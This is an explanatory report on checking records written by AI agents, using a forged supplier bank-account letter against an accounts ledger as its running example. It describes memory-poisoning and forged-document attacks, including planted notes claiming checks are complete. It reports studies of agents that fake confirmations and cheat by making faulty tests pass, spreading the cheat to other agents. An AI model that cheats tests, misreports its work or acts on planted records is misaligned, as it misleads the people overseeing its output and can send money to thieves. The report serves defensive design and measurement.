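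| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Having the mammogram on the screen the whole time didn't protect the radiologists from wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. However, the experiment only compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

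Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, a much higher rate than a company would tolerate from an agent that writes to its ledger. Rarer errors could make the problem worse, because approvers who seldom see mistakes have less reason to be suspicious.

### Approval fatigue and rare errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. In the test that Hyrax describes, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is more worrying than the high approval rate, and could be due to tiredness or a growing expectation that the next command will be fine.

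Suppose an approver reads 200 ledger entries a day and 2% are wrong. Over ten days, the approver would see 40 wrong entries among 1,960 correct ones. If the rates for commands also applied to ledger entries, the approver would stop about seven of the 40 when fresh and two when worn down.

Some people respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge, with some reports in both groups. People who turn prompts off don't always stop paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This approach works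 for a programmer watching one agent, but is less likely to work for an accounts department whose agents enter invoices overnight.

Letting people write their own rules in advance may not solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

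### What happens to review when output doubles

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and review changed in several ways:

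| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had about 310. On these figures, the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This is the pattern one would expect if people have a fixed amount of time for careful reading, although a good change may need no comment.

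He and colleagues measured how much people reviewed, but not what share of defects they found or whether that share fell as changes grew longer. Human code review can also be inconsistent: METR found that maintainers rejected some patches that their own projects had already merged.

Other programmers report similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects on GitHub, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. For people the study calls fleet operators, the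 review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### Whether reversions measure quality

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise at He and colleagues' company. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this share is a weak measure of how many defects got through.

Someone has to notice a defect before reverting the change that caused it, and programmers often fix the defect with a new change instead. At the usage level of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which suggests that the new code wasn't causing many immediate problems.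 The number of reversions can also grow while their share of all changes stays steady, and reversions per developer rose 1.4 times.

Reversals are an even weaker measure for a ledger, because a wrong entry doesn't crash anything. A company that never compares its entries with the receiving log could have a very low reversal rate even if its ledger is very inaccurate.

### How much executives trust unreviewed output

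Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals in 2026, including 847 top executives. *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (Workiva, 2026) reports that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. Yet 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached board members or people outside the company. If both figures cover the same executives, at least 10% were confident in unreviewed output and also reported such errors.

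FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* adds that the confidence question was about AI output in annual reports, and that 76% of practitioners also expressed confidence. The 26% is a share of companies, not an error rate. It would include companies with one error as well as those with hundreds, but leave out any whose auditors never looked. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports a survey in which more than six in ten financial services professionals believed that an AI error had got into work for clients. That figure measures belief, so it may include unconfirmed errors.

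### Designing the approval

Showing the record beside its sources can help an approver. For invoice 7731, the screen would list 12 monitors ordered, 10 received and 12 billed next to the $4,800 entry. The approver would no longer have to find the receiving log, but the mammogram experiment suggests that some approvers would still accept the agent's entry. Highlighting the difference between 10 and 12 should help more. Software that can highlight the difference can also hold the entry automatically, leaving the person to decide whether to call the warehouse, dispute the bill or wait for the other two monitors.

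The system could also ask for the approver's own answer first. The approver would open the receiving log, type "10" and only then see the agent's entry. This prevents the agent's figure from influencing the approver's, and the large effect of wrong suggestions on radiologists is the best argument for it. But it takes almost as long as entering the invoice by hand, so a company might reserve it for large payments. It also fails if the approver copies the quantity from the invoice.

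The decline after 50 prompts is a reason to keep batches small. Shorter sessions might keep an approver closer to the early rate, but that rate was only 17%, so breaks alone would leave most errors in place. Asking fewer, larger questions may help more. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only about 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that already ask for approval of a whole plan, and others that interrupt only when an agent tries to leave a restricted area.

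Sending people only disputed records reduces their workload the most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and automatic checks flag 60 entries, including 15 of the wrong ones. The approver reads 60 entries instead of 1,000, and one in four is wrong instead of one in 50, which gives the approver more reason to stay alert. But the other five wrong entries merge without anyone seeing them. To keep that number low, the automatic checks need to compare entries with the warehouse's count, not just look for disagreements between agents.

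Some tools let an approver edit an agent's action before approving it, which is quicker than rejecting it and waiting for the agent to try again. But an approver who changes $4,800 to $4,000 is now the author of the new amount, so the edited entry should go back through the merge checks and, for a large payment, to a different approver.

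## Detecting records meant to deceive

An approver can compare a proposal with its source documents, but this check fails if somebody wrote the documents to deceive. Suppose the company owes $4,000 to supplier 218 for invoice 7731. Before it pays, a forger sends a letter on the supplier's letterhead that gives the forger's own bank account as the supplier's new one. An agent reads the letter and proposes to change the account in the supplier record from one ending in 4410 to one ending in 9027.

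False records like this can come from three sources:

- **An outsider** puts false content or hidden instructions into something an agent reads, as the forger does here.
- **A compromised agent**, which an attacker controls, writes the false account number itself and may add a note that somebody has confirmed it.
- **An agent that misreports to score well** may involve no thief at all. If the company measures agents by how many updates they complete, one may write "confirmed by phone" when nobody has called, because updates with that note pass.

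### Which earlier checks pass the letter

| Check | Result for the new account | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format and reference rules | Passes | The number has a valid form and supplier 218 exists |
| Three-way merge | Passes | Only one agent changed the field |
| Version check | Passes | The supplier record has not changed since the agent read it |
| Double entry | Passes | The payment still has equal debits and credits |
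| Three-way matching | Passes | The company really does owe $4,000 |
| Second model, given the letter | Probably passes | The proposal matches the letter |
| Approval by a manager | Probably passes | The screen shows a letter that supports the change |
| Anomaly detection | May flag it | The account is new, but so is the account in every genuine change |
| Bank reconciliation | Passes | The ledger and the bank both show a $4,000 payment |
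| Supplier's statement | Catches it late | The supplier still lists the invoice as unpaid |

Most of these checks test the debt, which is real, and none asks the supplier about the account before the money leaves.

### Why screening misses a plain lie

Many defences search the text that agents read for hidden instructions, but a forged letter can deceive an agent without any. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested how plain false statements in an agent's stored memory affect its answers. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, Karunanidhi added three short exchanges containing the same wrong answer, such as a claim that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. These 360 exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory but cut accuracy from 85% to 30%.

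The memory system screened every entry before storing it, but refused none of the 360 false exchanges. In other tests, the screen caught 83.2% of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless text containing suspicious words. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen of the same kind would not help, because detecting the false exchanges would require the user's actual playlist count. Similarly, rereading the letter can't establish who owns the bank account.

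*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents typically save whatever they decide to remember without checking it, and later treat it as trusted knowledge. On average, 50.46% of attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, got a false entry into memory.

Success rates like these don't show how often real attackers would succeed. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that many earlier attacks required direct access to the agent or its memory, and that one worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. Mailing a forged letter, however, requires no such access.

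### Notes that a check is already complete

A false record can also stop a check from running. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes planted notes such as "validation of this source is complete". An agent that mistakes such a note for its own earlier work skips the validation. A planted note that reads "bank details confirmed" could similarly lead an agent to skip checking a supplier's record.

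One defence looks for signs of forgery in the records. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that its filter, SENTINEL, reduced the attack's success rate to as low as 0% and raised no false alarms on 326 harmless records. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* instead verifies what the agent did. This check takes about 0.12% as long as a single model call.

The second approach suits a merge check better because it doesn't depend on the note's wording. Merge software could ignore the agent's note and look for the call in the phone system's log. This would also catch an agent that invented a call to finish its work. But the log would show only that a call took place, so the software would still need the supplier's answer from whoever made the call.

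### When false entries reach shared memory

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied false entries that spread through a team's memory. An attacker controlled three of the eight agents in each team. The defence, also called MAPLE-Guard, applies fixed rules when an agent writes or retrieves an entry, when the entry moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. The rules are based on where the entry came from, who has passed it on and whether it contains claims of its own reliability.

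In a test based on LongMemEval, Xiong and colleagues counted how often an honest agent retrieved a false entry and then failed the task. This happened in 0.9% of final answers with all four checks in place. Removing the check between private and shared memory raised the rate to 14.5%, the largest increase from removing any single check. That check serves much the same purpose as a merge check, so the result supports checking records before other agents can read them.

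The guard relied partly on reference answers, which a company would not have, to identify entries that had led to failures. In a separate test, removing that feedback raised the damage rate from 0.1% to 16.3%. The guard also did little for large teams, lowering the rate from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50 agents.

### Reaching agreement when some members lie

Computer scientists use the term Byzantine fault for a member of a system that may do anything, including telling different members different things. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), who imagined generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. One member sends a value to the rest, and the method must meet two conditions:

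1. All honest recipients accept the same value.
2. If the sender is honest, they accept the value it sent.

Lamport and colleagues showed that, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so it needs at least four to tolerate one.

To see why three are too few, suppose agent A sends the supplier's account number to agents B and C, which then tell each other what they received. Consider two cases:

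- **C is faulty.** A sends 4410 to both. C falsely tells B that A sent 9027.
- **A is faulty.** A sends 4410 to B and 9027 to C. C truthfully tells B that A sent 9027.

B receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. A is honest in the first case, so B must accept 4410 there, and therefore in the second case too. By the same reasoning, C must accept the number it received directly from A, which is 9027 in the second case. B and C are both honest in that case, but they end up with different accounts.

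Adding agent D solves the problem. A sends a number to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received, and each accepts the majority of the three numbers it now holds:

| Faulty agent | What it does | Numbers each honest recipient holds | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Tells B and C that A sent 9027 | 4410, 4410, 9027 | 4410 |
| A | Sends 4410 to B and C, but 9027 to D | 4410, 4410, 9027 | 4410 |

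If A sends three different numbers, nobody finds a majority, and all three recipients use a default they agreed on in advance. For a supplier record, a sensible default is to leave the account unchanged.

Tolerating *f* faulty members takes at least 3*f* + 1 members in total, which follows from the three-agent case. Suppose a method let 3*f* members tolerate *f* faulty ones. Three agents could then use it by each simulating *f* members. One faulty agent would control only *f* of them, so the three agents could tolerate it, which is impossible. Tolerating two faulty members therefore takes at least seven members, and tolerating three takes at least ten.

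Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. If A signs two different numbers, B and C can show each other the signed messages and see that A is faulty. Three agents can then tolerate one faulty member.

With or without signatures, the method ensures that honest agents agree on a value, but not that the value is true. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless data, and they recommend several separate devices for important inputs, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. In the case of the forged letter, agent A may be honest. It reads 9027 and sends 9027, and the method works as designed, so every honest agent agrees on the forger's account.

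### Why ten copies are not ten votes

If a company asks ten copies of one model to check a deceptive letter, the letter can fool all ten. The company therefore can't rely on the 3*f* + 1 rule, which for ten copies works only if no more than three fail.

Suppose ten copies of a model each check a forged letter, and the letter has a 20% chance of fooling any one copy. If the copies erred independently, six or more would accept the letter only about 0.6% of the time. But copies of one model probably share most of their errors, so the true figure would be much closer to 20%.

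Voting helps more when the voters see different evidence. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested a system that finds 20 relevant entries in memory and runs a model five times, each time with five of those entries chosen at random. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides which answer the system returns. If one of the 20 entries is false, each run has a 25% chance of including it, and the chance that at least three of the five runs include it is about 10.4%.

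In Sharma's test, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 93–100% to 8.0%. The rate was 37.8% when there were only 11 entries to choose from. The forged letter may be the only document that mentions the new account, leaving nothing else to sample. Old invoices would show the previous account, but they would contradict a genuine change too.

### What signatures and hash-linked logs prove

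CRDTs, the data structures that merge without reporting conflicts, normally rely on every member following the rules. *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant* (Kleppmann, 2022) describes how a malicious member can break them. Members often number their updates and compare the latest numbers to see whether anything is missing. A malicious agent can send account 4410 to one member and account 9027 to another, labelling both as update number 1. When the two members compare update numbers, they conclude that they have the same data and never discover the difference. Signatures alone do not prevent this, because the agent can sign both updates.

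Kleppmann's solution identifies each update by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Each update links to the updates just before it by including their hashes. If two members have the same latest hashes, they must have the same history. If the hashes differ, the members follow the links back and exchange the missing updates. Each member decides whether an update is valid using only the earlier updates that the update links to, directly or through others, so all honest members reach the same decision.

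This works with any number of malicious members, as long as the honest ones can communicate with each other. It avoids the 3*f* + 1 limit because members keep both updates instead of having to choose one. Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein (2021) had already shown that some CRDTs tolerate any number of malicious members. Kleppmann expects that most existing designs can be adapted but leaves the detailed proof to later work. Every honest member would still hold both account numbers, and somebody would have to decide which one to pay.

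A hash-linked log makes later tampering visible because changing an old entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the link in the next entry. The company should store the latest hash somewhere else, because anyone who controls the whole log could rebuild all the links. The links also don't prove when someone wrote an entry. Kleppmann notes that a malicious member can add updates that appear to come from far in the past.

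A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed this exact content, but not that the content is true or that the signer checked it. Sharma's system signs each entry that arrives through the normal route and ignores unsigned ones. This cut the success rate of unsigned false entries from 93–100% to 0%, but the system still signed false entries from legitimate users.

If an agent signs the supplier update, investigators will know which agent to examine. The supplier's own signature on the letter would be better evidence, as long as the company had the supplier's key before the letter arrived.

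### How cheating spreads between agents

An agent that misreports can also influence the agents that read its work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and required them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

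In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, behaved very differently depending on what the record contained:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
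| A cheat after review by another AI model | 34% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In the last experiment, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat later cheated themselves. Rejecting a cheat kept it from counting as accepted work, but other agents could still read it and learn a method that passed the test.

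Telling agents the acceptance rule alone also encouraged cheating. Of 68 single agents told that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated without seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and weren't told the rule.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Nothing in these networks carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

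The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass. Most invoices have a correct entry that would pass, so agents that enter them have less reason to cheat. The experiments more closely resemble the case of an agent that must obtain a supplier's confirmation but can't get an answer.

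Agents have also adopted one another's exploits outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The foundation cautions that it isn't yet clear how strongly the suggestions influenced the agents, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

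### What agents should see of each other's proposals

Vaid's results are a good reason to keep unmerged and rejected proposals out of what other agents read. If an agent sees a rejected update with the note "confirmed by phone", it may copy the note. Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread, but doing so would at least remove the example. The company can keep the full proposals in a log for auditors and reviewers.

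Hiding everything would cause other problems. For example, two agents that share a $10,000 budget need to account for each other's orders. The merge software can show them that $6,000 is already reserved without revealing the proposal or its justification. It can also give "nobody has confirmed the new account" as the reason for a rejection and leave out the note that failed.

Warnings work best before the system accepts a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no acceptance label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. In another experiment, an honest agent's note inside the record made almost no difference. The merge software should therefore send a warning directly to each agent.

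Starting a new session may also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

Vaid also recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. An accounts department could do something similar by calling a random sample of suppliers to check that the confirmations in its records took place.

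### Marking records that come from untrusted input

Merge software can label every record that an agent derived from outside material. The supplier's new account number would then have a label such as "from a letter, unconfirmed". Most outside documents are genuine, so the label identifies the number's source but doesn't show whether the number is false.

Such marks are easy to lose. If an agent summarises the letter and another agent copies the account number from the summary, the number may appear to come from the company's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested five kinds of defence on eight models. When attackers disguised the origin of a false entry in similar ways, they succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that judged content and 47% against one that traced how the entry was derived. A defence that permanently tied each entry's authority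 to its original source reduced the rate to 0% and still allowed every legitimate action in the test.

For a ledger, software could set the mark using the read set it records as the agent works. If the agent opened an outside letter during the task, its proposal would carry the mark even if the agent never mentioned the letter in its explanation. This would mark some proposals unnecessarily, and almost every payable would carry a mark because invoices also come from outside. The company should use marks to decide which changes need more evidence, not to reject every marked change.

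In Karunanidhi's experiments, simply giving outside material less weight could raise or lower accuracy. The system's default setting had no measurable effect on the attack. A stronger setting raised accuracy from 31.67% to 70% when most outside material was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside, the ranking excluded all of them, and accuracy fell to 4.17%.

Other defences restrict what outside data can make an agent do. CaMeL, for example, prevents untrusted data from changing the program an agent follows. As Karunanidhi points out, this kind of protection doesn't stop an agent from accepting false data as true. An agent with permission to update bank details can still enter the wrong account number.

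### Confirming sensitive fields through a separate channel

The supplier's bank account needs confirmation through a channel that the forger doesn't control:

1. The merge software holds the change and any payment to the new account.
2. An employee calls the supplier on a phone number that the company had confirmed before the letter arrived.
3. The employee asks which account the supplier uses, without reading out the new number.
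4. The employee enters the answer, and the software releases the change only if the two numbers match.

When an agent proposes changing a supplier's bank account, it shouldn't choose the phone number for the confirmation call or report the supplier's answer. Phone numbers and email addresses need the same protection as bank accounts, because an earlier forged letter could have replaced the supplier's number with the forger's. A small trial payment is a poor substitute for the call because it shows only that the account can receive money.

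Calling every supplier about every invoice would take too long, but suppliers rarely change banks, so it would be practical to call only when the bank details change. The call would still miss the forgery if the forger worked in the supplier's accounts office and answered the phone.

### Limits for each agent

Limits on account changes and payments reduce the loss when a false change gets through. For example, a company could let each agent propose at most two bank account changes a day and cap payments to a new account at $5,000 in its first month. A forger who redirected the $4,000 payment for invoice 7731 would still receive it, but would not receive a later payment of $60,000.

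The payment limit should apply to the receiving account as well as to each agent. If ten agents could each send $5,000 to the same account, the forger could collect $50,000. Software outside the agents has to enforce both limits, since a compromised agent could ignore its own limit.

It is unsafe to remove checks because an agent has a good track record. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally for a long time, builds trust and then starts writing false entries. A trust score based on past behaviour would be highest just before the first false entry. A company could give a reliable agent more routine invoices to enter and still require a phone call to confirm every new bank account.

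## Measuring how many wrong records get through

A company has to estimate its residual error rate, the share of merged records that are wrong, because nobody notices the wrong records that pass its merge checks. It can directly count only the records that the checks block.

### A worked example with three checks

Suppose agents write 10,000 proposals, 300 of them are wrong, and no check blocks a correct record. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

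| Check | Wrong records that reach it | Share caught | Number caught | Wrong records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| Comparison with independent evidence | 210 | 60% | 126 | 84 |
| Model reviewer | 84 | 50% | 42 | 42 |

The checks block 258 records in total. The other 9,742 merge, and 42 of those are wrong, so the residual error rate is 0.43%.

The reviewer's 50% catch rate is the least reliable of these assumptions. A reviewer that catches half of all wrong records in a test may do worse here, because the earlier checks have removed many of the easier ones. If it also tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the agent that wrote the records, it might catch only 20% of the 84. About 67 wrong records would then merge, for a rate of 0.69%.

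Auditors combine risks in a similar way. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, gives this model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk that a serious misstatement remains undetected after the audit. IR is the risk that the misstatement occurs, and CR is the risk that the company's own controls miss it. AP is the risk that the auditor's broader comparisons also miss it, and TD is the risk that detailed tests then fail to find it. AP and TD apply only to misstatements that the earlier steps missed. A company should likewise measure its model reviewer on records that have already passed the other checks.

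*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among outputs that a system releases without review. Applied to merge checks, it becomes:

residual error rate = *p* × (1 − *R*) ÷ (1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *R* is the combined recall of the checks, and *b* is the share of proposals they block. In the first version of the example, the residual error rate is 3% × 14% ÷ 97.42%, or 0.43%. If only 1% of proposals were wrong, it would be about 0.14% with the same 86% recall. A low residual error rate may therefore be due to accurate agents rather than good checks.

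### Sampling merged records

The most direct way to estimate the rate is to draw merged records at random and check each one thoroughly. If a share *u* of all merged records is wrong, the chance that *n* random records are all correct is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *u* or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

*n* ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *u*)

| Residual error rate to rule out | Records needed, all correct |
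|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a quick approximation, if all *n* records checked are correct, the rate of wrong records is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. In the PCAOB's example, which is close to the first row, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the deviation rate is probably below 5%. These are deviations from a control, such as a missing approval, and many of them won't produce a wrong record.

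A sample of 299 records can contain an error even when the true rate is below 1%. At the worked example's rate of 0.43%, it would be error-free only about 27% of the time. If the company allows for one error, it needs 473 records to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. It should choose the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance, because adding records until the result looks good lowers the actual confidence below 95%. For continuous monitoring, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid however often someone checks it.

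The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that errors on invoices from the same supplier are not independent, because a layout that causes an error once may cause it every time. Suppose the 299 records come from 30 suppliers, about ten from each, and errors within a supplier have a correlation of 0.1. The sample then provides only as much information as about 160 independent records, and finding no errors supports a limit of about 1.9% instead of 1%.

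Testing several fields also requires a larger sample. Separate 95% confidence results for the supplier, amount and account don't give 95% confidence in all three together. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the three fields raises the required sample from 299 records to 408.

A large sample doesn't help if the person checking it uses the wrong evidence, such as the supplier's invoice alone. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, and notes that it remains even if an auditor examines every item. A sample of ledger entries also can't reveal an invoice that nobody entered. To find missing invoices, the company has to start from other records, such as later payments or the receiving log.

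### Planting errors

To measure recall, a company can plant wrong records among the real proposals and count how many its checks catch. If they catch 30 of 40, the estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 87%. If the true recall were about 59%, the checks would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 30 or more, and if it were about 87%, they would have the same chance of catching 30 or fewer.

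The same test can estimate how many real errors got through:

real errors in total ≈ real errors caught × planted errors ÷ planted errors caught

If the checks also caught 120 real errors, the estimated total is about 160, so about 40 got through. Because the recall is uncertain, the number that got through could be anywhere from under 20 to over 80. Harlan Mills introduced this method to software testing, according to Briand, El Emam and colleagues in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Later critics argued that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low.

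How many wrong records get through also depends heavily on the kind of error. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) planted errors in data that people had copied from research documents. The model flagged one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed every swapped row and column, 40 wrong cells in all, and cited page numbers to support the wrong values. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best automated reviewer caught 27% of the errors planted in 115 scientific papers.

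Errors planted to test reviewers often contradict something else in the same document. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one sample error changes a paper's summary to report a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results report 2.25. A reviewer can find that error by reading the paper alone, but the entry for invoice 7731 agrees with its invoice, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error. A fairer test would take an old delivery that arrived with goods missing, write a new entry from the supplier's invoice, and leave the real receipt in the warehouse's system for the checks to find.

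Reviewers shouldn't know how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared models that knew the number of errors with models that didn't. Knowing the number raised GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20.

Planted errors can also test human approvers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known-bad outputs into the approval queue and tracking how many the approvers catch. The merge software has to withdraw each planted record after the decision so that nobody acts on it. Planting too many may make approvers unusually alert, in which case they will normally catch a smaller share of errors than the test suggests.

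### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, needs no planted errors. Two reviewers check the same records separately, and the overlap between their findings indicates how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, with 30 in common:

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
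|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer found it** | 30 | 30 |
| **First reviewer missed it** | 20 | Unknown |

The second reviewer found 30 of the first reviewer's 60 errors, or half. If that reviewer found half of all the errors, the 50 findings imply a total of 100:

total errors ≈ 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the reviewers found 80 different errors out of an estimated total of about 100, so they missed about 20. This calculation requires the two reviewers' findings to be independent, as El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) explain in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*.

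When both reviewers miss the same errors, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. For example, if there are another 50 short deliveries that neither reviewer can detect because both see only invoices, the true total is 150, but the formula still gives 100.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the capture-recapture method on documents with known defects, which NASA software professionals had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. With four or five, the best versions had a median error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults.

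False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If 10 of the second reviewer's 50 findings are not errors, the correct calculation is 60 × 40 ÷ 30, which gives 80 instead of 100. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* while counting links between parts of a computer-checked proof. They compared a text search with a complete list of the links. Of the search's matches, 81.8% were correct, and the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. Someone should therefore confirm each reported error before it goes into the formula.

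A simpler method is to ask reviewers what share of the errors they think they found. El Emam and colleagues tried this with 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom, and the median error in the estimates was zero, although individual estimates could be far off. A model's stated confidence may be a worse guide. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a model to classify patients' treatment histories, which people then reviewed in stages. The actual error rate had fallen to 5% once people had reviewed about 63% of the patients, but estimates based on the model's confidence stayed above 5% until they had reviewed 84%.

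### Materiality and audit samples

An auditor usually wants to know whether the accounts are wrong by enough to matter, not how many entries are wrong. A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. The auditor sets a tolerable misstatement for each account, then projects the errors in a sample onto the whole account. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements. The sample covers one-twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000.

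In another of its examples, a $1 million account has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. An auditor who projects a misstatement of $10,000 from the sample can be reasonably assured that the true figure is within that limit, but may not be if the projection is close to $50,000, because the sample could have missed some errors. The $800 overstatement on invoice 7731 is far too small to matter on its own, but 63 like it would total $50,400 and exceed the limit. The standard therefore requires auditors to consider misstatements together. They must also consider the causes, since even a small fraud may point to a larger problem.

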